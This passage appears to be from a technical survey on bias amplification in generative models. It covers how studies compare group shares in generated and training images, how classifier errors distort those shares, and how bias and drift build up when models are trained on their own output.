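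Later training can shift some of a language model's associations away from the traditional majority. *SPAGBias* (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3 8B which gender it associated with various places. The base model strongly favoured men for every public space. The instruction-tuned version, which had gone through the later training stages, favoured women for some of them, but both versions were far from neutral.

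Tuning can also weaken a group difference that a faithful simulation should contain. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as they played people with given characteristics. It reports that sensitive characteristics had less influence in the tuned version, by 10.8 points for race and 5.3 for religion. When the researchers gave both models the same plain prompt, however, the values differed by only 0.6 points. The drop therefore seems to depend on the chat format normally used with the tuned model, and not on its changed parameters alone. The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the earlier fine-tuning on examples.

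Commercial image generators combine all these influences. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) used four prompts that mention no gender to produce 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A classifier labelled 61.5% of the people as women, but the two systems differed. Gemini showed mostly women for every prompt. GPT Image showed men in more than 90% of the images for "a human being" and "an individual", and women in 72.5% for "someone". Outsiders see only the finished images, so they can't tell how much of this comes from the training data, the guidance or the preference training.

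## How to tell real amplification from a faulty comparison

Researchers test whether a generator amplifies bias by comparing a group's share of the generated records with its share of the training records. An error in either share can look like a change made by the model. If the data is a table that lists each person's group, researchers can count both shares directly. Photographs seldom come with group labels, so researchers have to infer each person's group from their appearance. Most image generators also work from a written prompt, so researchers have to decide which training images to compare with the output.

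The ideal generator shows which images those are. Given the prompt "a photo of an engineer", its share of women is

P(woman | caption = "a photo of an engineer"),

which can differ from the share of women among all the engineers in the training data. A valid comparison therefore uses training images whose captions resemble the prompt. It also labels both sets of images in the same way and includes enough of them. Suppose women make up 25% of the people in two very large collections, and a researcher draws 500 images from each. The difference between the two measured shares has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. For a real change of 2 points to stand out by two standard deviations, each sample would need about 3,750 images.

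### The original amplification score

The usual measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label photographs, not models that generate them. For an activity o and a gender g, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c counts the photographs with that combination and the sum runs over all genders. In the training set of imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity, women were 66% of the people cooking. When a trained model labelled new photographs, women were 84% of the people it labelled as cooking. The mean amplification over all activities is

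(1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_o (b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)).

Here b* is the score in the training data, b̃ is the score in the model's labels and |O| is the number of activities. For each gender, the inner sum includes only the activities in which that gender is over-represented in the training data. Over 212 activities, the mean amplification was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. It was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender's share of the training data was above 70%.

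This result is consistent with the argument that a perfectly fitted generator copies its data, because a labelling model picks the most probable answer for each photograph instead of drawing one at random. If the photographs gave no clue to the cook's gender, the model would be most accurate if it always answered "woman", which would raise the share of women from 66% to 100%. A generator at a temperature of zero also picks the most probable option each time.

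Zhao and colleagues assume that the new photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs. Applying the score to image generators requires a similar assumption about the prompts, and that assumption often fails.

### Captions that mention gender when it is unexpected

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the link between gender and occupation. They adapted the score to

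A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and T is the percentage in the training images. A fall from 25% to 10% gives 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification.

The researchers generated 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a chef". For each occupation, they also drew 500 training images at random from those whose captions contained the word in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label gender in both sets, and kept only images with a single face and a label probability of at least 0.9. In a check on 200 images, CLIP's labels matched the majority label of seven human labellers 98% of the time. By this comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified bias by an average of 12.57 points.

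The researchers illustrate what is wrong with this figure using engineers. In their example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% in the generated ones. Some training captions state the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Women are 40% of the engineers with such captions and 10% of the others. For these numbers to give 25% overall, half the captions must state gender, so 100 training images would divide like this:

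| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states gender | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Caption does not state gender | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All training images | 25 | 75 | 25% |

The prompt doesn't state a gender, so the second row is the right comparison, and a generator that produces 10% women matches its share of women exactly. This example simplifies the detailed results, in which women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 10.6% of those in the output, depending on the prompt and model version. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still uses the fall from 25% to 10% as its example of amplification, without the correction.

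In the table, the captions state gender for 80% of the women but only 40% of the men. A likely reason is that people who write captions mention what a reader would not assume. The captions of female mechanics in LAION state gender 68% of the time, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women are 17.6% of all the mechanics in the sample, so among captions that do not state gender their share should be about

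0.176 × 0.32 / (0.176 × 0.32 + 0.824 × 0.70) ≈ 9%.

Across occupations, female wording was less common in the captions where women were more common in the images, with a correlation of −0.46.

Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Some training captions with the word "president" describe presidents of companies or local associations, whereas the prompt mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried using only the 500 captions that a text-comparison model rated closest in meaning to each prompt. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

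| Captions of the training images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that do not state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar to the prompt, gender not stated | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification came from the choice of training images. In version 1.4, the remainder ranged from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. Some of the remainder may be real amplification, since guidance can increase an imbalance.

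The researchers then used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. The average is this low partly because about 60% of the captions state gender, and the model matched the stated gender 98% of the time. For the other captions, where the model had to supply the gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

The averages leave out some of the largest changes, because the score measures distance from 50% and the researchers excluded occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images but 18.3% of those that version 1.4 generated for the "face" prompt. For the same prompt, the share of women among surgeons rose from 30.2% to 82.5%, but the "portrait" prompt gave only 15.6%. These comparisons use the unmatched captions, so part of the change may be spurious. Still, a study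 of whether a generator copies its data should report the difference G − T for each occupation as well as the amplification score.

In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (2023), Friedrich, Brack and colleagues had earlier counted how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed an imbalance. They compared 250 generated images for each of about 150 occupations with a total of 1.8 million images from LAION-5B, using the same classifier, FairFace, to label both sets. The imbalance was larger in the generated images for 56% of occupations, smaller for 22%, and within 4 points of the LAION-5B figure for the remaining 22%.

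Friedrich and colleagues chose the training images by using CLIP to compare each picture, not its caption, with the prompt. A photograph captioned "female firefighter" could therefore count towards the training share, although the prompt did not ask for a woman. The same mismatch inflated the 12.57 points. CLIP also associates men more closely than women with engineering, so its search may have missed some women in such jobs, which would hide amplification. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP's bias may have affected the search.

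Samples of 250 add noise to the count. If the true share is 50%, a model that reproduced it exactly would still fall outside the 4-point margin about one time in five. For most occupations, chance is about as likely to shrink an imbalance as to enlarge it, so it can't easily explain why amplified imbalances were more than twice as common as reduced ones, though the caption mismatch could.

A larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), avoids choosing a single matched set for each prompt. It labels the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller relative of LAION-5B. It finds that a straight-line fit, based on how often each gender appears with particular words, predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence that the models inherit their bias from the data,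 but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a straight line would still fit perfectly if a model doubled every occupation's distance from 50%.

### Newer image models and labour statistics

Most developers of newer image generators don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. Recent studies compare the output with labour statistics instead, and some call the difference amplification. That difference includes both whatever the model adds and the gap between the workforce and the photographs the model learned from, and this gap may be large.

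*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial generators including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Each model received the same 75 prompts, none of which mentioned gender.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

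A general tilt towards men fits all three rows better than Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, because in typically female jobs the images are slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3, but with about 75 images per model, each figure has a margin of error of around 11 points.

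In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion using 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. Women's share of the images was below their share of the US workforce by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in 3 Medium. Even for the ten historically female-dominated occupations, a classifier labelled 57.6% of the people as men.

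Results for the same model can differ widely between studies. In Seshadri and colleagues' images of teachers from Stable Diffusion 1.5, between 58% and 87% were women, depending on the prompt. Gupta and Brown report that 76% to 83% of the teachers were men for the three oldest versions, including 1.5. The two teams used different prompts and different classifiers, and either difference could explain the conflict. Gupta and Brown's classifier, DeepFace, agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 images, but 50 images are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. Comparing the share of women in one study's training data with the share in the other's generated images could therefore show a large shift that the model did not cause.

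Prompt wording alone can have a large effect. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used the commercial generator Midjourney to make two images for each of 67 occupations, each from a different kind of prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role.

### How labelling errors change a measured share

Suppose 10% of the people in a set of generated images are women. A classifier labels 90% of the women correctly (a sensitivity of 0.90) and 95% of the men correctly (a specificity of 0.95). The share it labels as women is

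0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135.

The classifier misses one percentage point of women but counts 4.5 points of men as women, because there are nine times as many men to mislabel. If human labellers had correctly found 10% women in the training data, comparing that figure with the classifier's 13.5% for the generated data would suggest that the generator had reduced the imbalance, although it had copied it exactly.

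A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can recover the true share by solving the equation:

true share = (measured share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85
= 0.10.

Using the same classifier for both sets removes the false shift only if its error rates are the same for both. In that case, the measured difference is 0.85 times the true one, so a real fall from 20% to 10% would appear as a fall from 22% to 13.5%. But generated faces may be easier to classify than real ones, for example because they look more typical of their gender. If specificity rose to 0.99 on the generated images, a true share of 10% would be measured as

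0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.099.

The training images, which have the same true share of women, would still give 13.5%, so the comparison would show women's share falling by 3.6 points when it had not changed.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured how much such errors matter in practice. They paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They compared these labels with classifier estimates before and after applying CLEAM, a correction of the same form as the one above. The table gives the share of women.

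| Generator and classifier | Human labels | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, classifier about 97% accurate | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, classifier about 86% accurate | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, classifier about 99% accurate | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

StyleGAN2 looks almost balanced when measured with the 86% accurate classifier, although nearly two thirds of its faces are women. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo with the face of an individual". When they changed "an individual" to "a person", the share of women, according to human labels, rose to 54.8%.

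These errors are larger than some of the improvements researchers had reported. Three earlier papers on fairer generators reported relative improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%. In Teo and colleagues' tests, the smallest relative error for a GAN was about 5%. The classifier that produced it was built from the same code as the one in the paper that reported 2.35%. An error shared by the two methods a paper compares partly cancels out, so the improvements may still be real, but measurements of this kind can't establish that without a correction.

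With corrected labels, the images from both GANs were less imbalanced than CelebA-HQ, the celebrity photographs the GANs were trained on. Tan and colleagues had found the opposite for StyleGAN2, using uncorrected labels.

The correction needs error rates that apply to the generated images. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real photographs, and these turned out to be a good approximation. The correction is also imprecise when the classifier is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies the sampling error by five.

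### A comparison without prompts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided the caption problem by training models that take no prompt and use no guidance. They trained one diffusion model on the celebrity faces in CelebA and another on the clothing pictures in DeepFashion. They also trained a classifier on the labels that come with both datasets, which cover attributes such as eyeglasses or sleeve length. At each stage of the diffusion models' training, they generated 10,000 images. They then used the classifier to label these images and a set of real validation images. They chose validation images over training images because the classifier might have memorised the training images' labels.

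The shift for each attribute is the absolute difference between its share of the generated images and its share of the validation images. The table shows the lowest average shift reached during training, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Clear-cut attributes | Graded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.71 | 3.25 |
| DeepFashion | 0.98 | 4.73 |

Clear-cut attributes include eyeglasses, hats, baldness and CelebA's label "male". Graded attributes include smiling, looking young and having an oval face. Random samples of 10,000 validation images differed much less from the full validation set than the generated images did, so the number of generated images doesn't explain the shifts. A second classifier with a different design gave similar results.

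The difference between the two kinds of attribute depends on the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier gives every image a score and assigns the attribute if the score exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the generator raises every score by a small amount δ without otherwise changing the distribution. The measured shift is then

∫ f(x) dx, from t − δ to t,

where f is the density of the scores before the change. This integral is the fraction of images that were just below the threshold. Few people are borderline cases of wearing glasses, but many have a borderline smile. If the density near the threshold is 0.10, a rise of 0.3 in every score moves 3% of the images across it. At a density of 0.01, the same rise moves only 0.3%.

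Zhang and colleagues used a density of 0.01 at the threshold to separate the two kinds of attribute. Their division mostly matches the results of an earlier study of how often people agree on CelebA's labels. A shift of several points in "smiling" may therefore mean that all the faces changed very slightly, not that the generator replaced many serious faces with cheerful ones.

The small shifts for clear-cut attributes are close to what the theory predicts for a well-fitted generator, but the test can't measure them precisely. CelebA's validation images show about 1,000 people, none of whom appear in the training images. The share of men among 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so differences between the two sets of people could account for much of the 0.71. On DeepFashion, the classifier recognised none of the leather clothes or square necklines in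 the validation images. These are two of that dataset's seven clear-cut attributes, and a classifier that hardly ever detects an attribute will show almost no shift in it. The average also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the generators enlarged or reduced the imbalances.

Attribute shifts also varied with the type and size of the model. On CelebA, BigGAN, a GAN, scored about as well as the large diffusion model on a combined measure of image quality, variety and novelty, but its shifts were considerably larger, so a good quality score doesn't guarantee that a generator has kept the proportions in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest mode collapse as a possible cause of the larger shifts. A smaller diffusion model also had larger shifts, similar to BigGAN's by the end of training. Both models' images looked more washed out and less detailed than the large diffusion model's,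 so part of their extra shift may come from the classifier misreading them.

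## What happens when models are trained on generated data

Generated records often become training data for another model. A bank that has deleted its real files for privacy may refit its generator to the synthetic ones, and developers who collect text and images from the web also collect the output of earlier models. A change too small to notice in one round of training can then build up over many rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the common view that each round compounds the biases of the one before. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error each round introduces and on how much real data remains in the training set.

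### Random drift with an ideal generator

Suppose a generator makes no errors of its own. In each round it learns the exact group shares in its training set and produces n records, which become the entire training set for the next round. If group B's share is x in one round, the number of its records in the next follows a binomial distribution with mean nx, so its expected share is again x. The expected share therefore stays at the original 30% over any number of rounds.

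A single run still wanders away from 30%, because nothing pulls it back. Each round multiplies the average of x(1 − x) by 1 − 1/n, so after t rounds the variance of the share is

x₀(1 − x₀) · [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t],

where x₀ is the starting share. With 1,000 records per round, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points after one round, 4.6 after ten and 14 after a hundred.

Eventually B's share reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, since a generator fitted to records from only one group never produces the other. If B takes over the whole dataset with probability q and otherwise disappears, its expected final share is q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q. The expected share stays at 30%, so B takes over in 30% of runs and disappears in 70%.

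Population geneticists know this process as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, with variants of a gene in place of groups. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives the binomial formula and explains why all types but one disappear in finite time. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the model to image generators fine-tuned on their own output. A standard approximation for the average number of rounds until only one group remains is

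−2n · [x₀ ln x₀ + (1 − x₀) ln(1 − x₀)].

For a 30% group, that is about 1,200 rounds if each round has 1,000 records and 12,000 rounds if each has 10,000. Very small groups can disappear much sooner. A group with 10 of the 1,000 records has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

This loss happens without any error that consistently favors one group. If 100 banks ran the process, about 70 would end up with only group A and about 30 with only group B, so B's average share would still be about 30%. The losses are permanent only because a share of zero can't recover. Yet the amplification score that Seshadri and colleagues used, which measures distance from equal shares, would rise by 30 points at every bank, because the distance grows from 20 points to 50. Repeating the whole chain several times from the same data can show whether a group disappeared through drift or through a bias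 against it, which a single run can't show.

Approval rates drift in the same way. Only one of the four kinds of record in the loan table remains in the end, and each kind's chance of being that one equals its original share. The last dataset contains only approved applicants from A in 42% of runs and only approved applicants from B in 9%. Before then, the parity gap may widen, close or reverse.

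### Model collapse and the value of old data

Real generators add their own errors to this drift. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the resulting deterioration "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of record disappear first, which puts small groups at particular risk. Later, the output loses most of its variety. After nine rounds of training on its own text, one language model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

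This kind of chain replaces the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. The drift example shows why this helps. Suppose the bank keeps its 1,000 original records, adds 1,000 synthetic ones in each round and refits the generator to the whole pool. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the variance each batch adds to B's share shrinks in proportion to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These terms have a finite sum, so the standard deviation of B's share stays below 1.2 percentage points however many rounds follow. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation approaches 46 points.

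Keeping the old data limits the damage but doesn't remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that synthetic records come to dominate such a pool, and that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also describes another remedy, adding new real data in every round. If the bank discards its old records but includes 100 new real ones in each set of 1,000, the standard deviation of B's share levels off at 3.3 points.

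Old data protects much less well against an error that is always in the same direction. If each generator overstates A's share by 2 points relative to its training pool, successive batches shift the pool by 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 points and so on. These shifts add up to about 8 points after 100 rounds, and their sum keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

### A bound that depends on new human data

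Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied directional errors in models that label or complete examples. They imagine a program that tags photographs on the web. Some people write their own tags, while others post the program's suggestions, and the developer later trains a new version on both kinds. In their formal procedure, training starts with examples labelled by people. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then trains the next model on all the examples so far. The photographs always come from the same distribution, so only the labels can become biased.

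In one of their examples, two thirds of the female health workers pictured are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels every new picture "nurse", which raises the share of nurses in the next training set. A model that samples its labels in proportion to the training data labels two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" and leaves the share unchanged.

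Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models' labels have, on average, nearly the same bias as the labels they were trained on. The difference may be at most δ, and this must hold for any labelling of the same inputs. They prove that the expected bias of such models then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

(m + k)/m · δ.

The factor comes from a balance between the two sources of labels. Suppose the bias in the training data exceeds the original bias by D. The model's labels then exceed it by at most D + δ, but they make up only k of every m + k new labels. The excess stops growing when

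D = k/(m + k) · (D + δ),

which gives D = (k/m) · δ. The model's own excess is then D + δ = (m + k)/m · δ.

If people label 1,000 new examples per round and the model labels 4,000, a δ of 2 percentage points gives a limit of 5 × 2 = 10 points. The share of health workers labelled as nurses could then rise from 67% to at most 77%. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit would be 4 points.

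This guarantee requires new human labels in every round, drawn from the original distribution. If people stop labelling, m is zero and the bound is infinite, even if the developer keeps all the original data. The assumption also fails if people start to imitate the model's labels. The theorem further requires that δ not grow with the dataset. It limits only the expected bias, so a single run can still drift. Even with an ideal sampler, for which δ = 0, group shares move at random.

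Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. The first used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. This stability is surprising because the classifier always chose the most likely label. They attribute it to distributional generalization, a tendency observed in networks that fit their training labels exactly. Among pictures they can't tell apart, such networks tend to reproduce the frequencies of the training labels.

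The second task used imSitu, the collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. For activities where women were 60–80% of the people shown, human annotators labelled about 70% of the people as women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. With δ at about 20 points, the bound allows the female share to reach 100%, even if half the new labels come from people. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities with a male majority, the models labelled more and more people as men, so the loop exaggerated both stereotypes.

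In the third, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection that included toxic text, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. Taori and Hashimoto compared top-p sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the bound, which they had calculated from the first model's error, and that error can underestimate δ. Although 23% of the original text was toxic, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, so feedback can also reduce an unwanted feature.

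### Image generators trained on their own output

Without new human data, groups can disappear from generated data within a few rounds of training. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of variational autoencoders in which each generator learned only from the previous one's images. They also trained a classifier on each generator's images, using labels from the previous classifier.

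Two of their four datasets, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), contained digits. They coloured the digits red or green to represent two groups, divided them into low (0–4) and high (5–9), and treated one of these classes as the favourable outcome. The chains ran for 40 generations on these datasets and for 5 to 10 on each of the other two, CelebA and FairFace (a collection of faces roughly balanced by race and gender).

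| Dataset | Generation at which the images became useless for training a classifier | What happened to the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 15 | High digits rose from 50% to about 80%, in both colours equally |
| Coloured SVHN | 5 | Low digits in the favoured colour rose from 42% to about 60% |
| CelebA | 1–5 | Men fell from 42% to 0% |
| FairFace | 1–5 | Groups and classes stayed balanced, but image quality collapsed |

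Drift is far too slow to explain the loss of men from CelebA, since with 10,000 images per generation it would typically move a 42% share by less than 2 points in ten generations. A more likely cause is that the generators' errors consistently went in one direction. The MNIST images gradually merged into a shape like an 8, which is a high digit, and the SVHN images into a shape like a 3, which is a low one. In CelebA, 51% of the original faces had the label "attractive", but the late images mostly received the label "unattractive". The category that came to dominate was therefore not always the largest one in the data. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will dominate.

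Part of the CelebA result may be measurement error. A classifier trained on real photographs labelled the gender of each generated face, and it may have labelled blurred, average faces as women.

In another experiment, Wyllie and colleagues kept the first generator and passed only the classifiers' labels from one generation to the next. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the coloured digits fell by 10–15%. On SVHN, the parity gap in the classifiers' predictions grew by about 0.2. Adding real images to half of each training set greatly slowed the damage in both kinds of chain.

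Wyllie and colleagues proposed a repair, STAR, that changes how each training batch is chosen. It draws about a quarter more images than the batch needs, then tries to fill an equal quota for every combination of group and class. If it draws too few images of some combination, it fills the remaining places with random ones. When they used STAR to train the generators, the groups and classes stayed better balanced, but accuracy fell on coloured MNIST and CelebA.

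Quotas can counteract drift and directional errors, but only while the generator still produces examples of the group. On FairFace, the generators produced too few images of the smallest combinations of race and age, and large disparities between races remained. Repeatedly choosing the few available images also gives their errors more weight in the next generation. Equal quotas are also a choice of reference distribution, and Wyllie and colleagues explicitly don't present them as a neutral ideal.

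### How selecting outputs adds a direction

People often choose which generated records to publish or reuse, and a slight preference for one group turns random drift into a steady trend. Suppose records from group B are 5% less likely to be kept than records from group A. If x is B's share of the dataset, each round multiplies B's odds, x/(1 − x), by 0.95. In a very large dataset, B's share falls from 30% to 20% after 10 rounds, 3% after 50 and 0.3% after 100. More records per round would slow random drift but not this decline. A preference for B would raise its share in the same way.

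New real data again sets a limit. If 10% of the records in each round are new and real, selection and replenishment balance when

x = 0.1 · 0.30 + 0.9 · 0.95x/(1 − 0.05x),

which gives a share of 22%. This is 8 points below the original share, but B no longer disappears.

The effect of preference training also compounds over repeated rounds. One round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so t rounds with the same rewards have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/t. The effect of low temperature compounds even faster, because each round raises the previous round's probabilities to a power. At a temperature of 0.9, one round widens the loan table's parity gap from 0.30 to 0.33, but after ten rounds the approval rates are 76% and 8%, a gap of 0.68.

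### Bias passed on through generated text

Developers also use language models to write extra text for small training sets. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "bias inheritance" for the bias that such text passes on or amplifies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 professional biographies, between 0% and 50% of which it had written itself. Six kinds of prompt deliberately introduced bias, and a seventh didn't mention gender.

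When the training data included generated text, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. A shortage of women in the generated text does not fully explain these effects, because with the neutral prompt Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. A model can therefore produce worse results for a group that is over-represented in the generated text it was trained on.

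Li and colleagues then repeated the process, mixing new real biographies with an equal amount of text generated from the neutral prompt in each round. Over the rounds, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, so the gap grew despite the new real data. Accuracy eventually declined for both groups. Taori and Hashimoto's bound allows some growth, since the bias can reach twice the initial error when human and model data are mixed equally.

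GPT-4o-mini changed in a different direction when Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones and trained it on the result. Its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and it recommended hiring fewer men. They suggest that earlier training to make the model fairer may have caused the reversal. If so, training on generated text strengthens the model's existing tendency, whether or not it matches the traditional stereotype.

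They also tried three remedies: placing a warning before generated text, masking words that identify a group, and penalizing differences between the internal representations of real and generated text during training. Each helped on some tasks. Masking worked best when only 5% of the text was generated, probably because it removes explicit references to a group but not subtler patterns.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through five rounds of training. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model generated new biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones or by writing complete texts when given three real examples. In some runs they kept training the same model, while in others they went back to the starting model each round.

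In the bias test, the model chose between two professions for real biographies it had not seen. The gap for each profession is the difference between how often the model was right about men and how often it was right about women. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps, in percentage points.

| Training text | Start | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
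| Continuations, same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations, starting model each time | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Complete texts, same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Complete texts, starting model each time | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap did not grow in the control chain, which was trained only on real text, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increases. Some professions changed far more than the average. In the first chain of continuations, the model was initially 9 points less likely to recognise male nurses than female ones, and after five rounds it was 43 points less likely. The gap for interior designers shrank from 30 points to 21. Neighbouring rounds of the same chain sometimes differ by more than 4 points, so the ranking of the four synthetic chains is uncertain.

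The gap may have narrowed back to 13.5 in the fourth row because the model became worse at the task, rather than because it recovered. By then, its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round of continuations supports this, since the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score barely changed. Their other evidence, that the text became easier for the model to predict, is weaker because they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is often more predictable than human writing. The later fall in MMLU scores is also weak evidence about the effect of synthetic data, because the model trained only on real text lost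 almost as much.

Repeated generation without retraining can give different results. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) started with sets of 50 instructions that had low, medium or high gender bias. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote five new instructions from each one, and its outputs became the prompts for the next round. The researchers measured the share of instructions whose meaning was much closer to one gender's typical examples, and the share of gendered instructions that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

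| Starting bias | Closeness in meaning, start to round 3 | Stereotypical pairs, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

By the first measure, low bias rose and higher bias fell, and Kattamuri and colleagues infer that the model has an equilibrium between 0.11 and 0.13. The evidence for that level is weak. The starting value of 0.080 represents only four of 50 instructions, the high-bias chain was still at 0.203 after the last round, and the second measure rose in the medium-bias chain while the first fell. It is still plausible that bias moves towards a fixed level in this setting, because Gemma's parameters never changed and so the same tendencies shaped the text in every round. In a chain with retraining, those tendencies can also shift.

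## What statistical parity and other definitions require of a dataset

Judging whether a generator's output is fair requires a definition of fairness for datasets, not just a measurement of how the generator changes a disparity. Most published definitions are for predictors and compare a prediction Ŷ across groups. A table of borrowers has features such as income, a group and a recorded decision, but no prediction. Jordon and colleagues conclude that a synthetic dataset is fair only relative to a given predictor, and they call a more general definition an open problem.

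### Parity in the labels

No dataset can force its users to be fair. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that someone could take any training data and still build a predictor that accepts only men. They set a more modest goal, which is that a user who simply tries to be accurate should end up with a fair predictor. They therefore place the condition on the labels, the column that a predictor learns to reproduce. For the loan table, the task is to

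minimise d(P, Q) subject to Q(approved | A) = Q(approved | B),

where d is any measure of distance between distributions.

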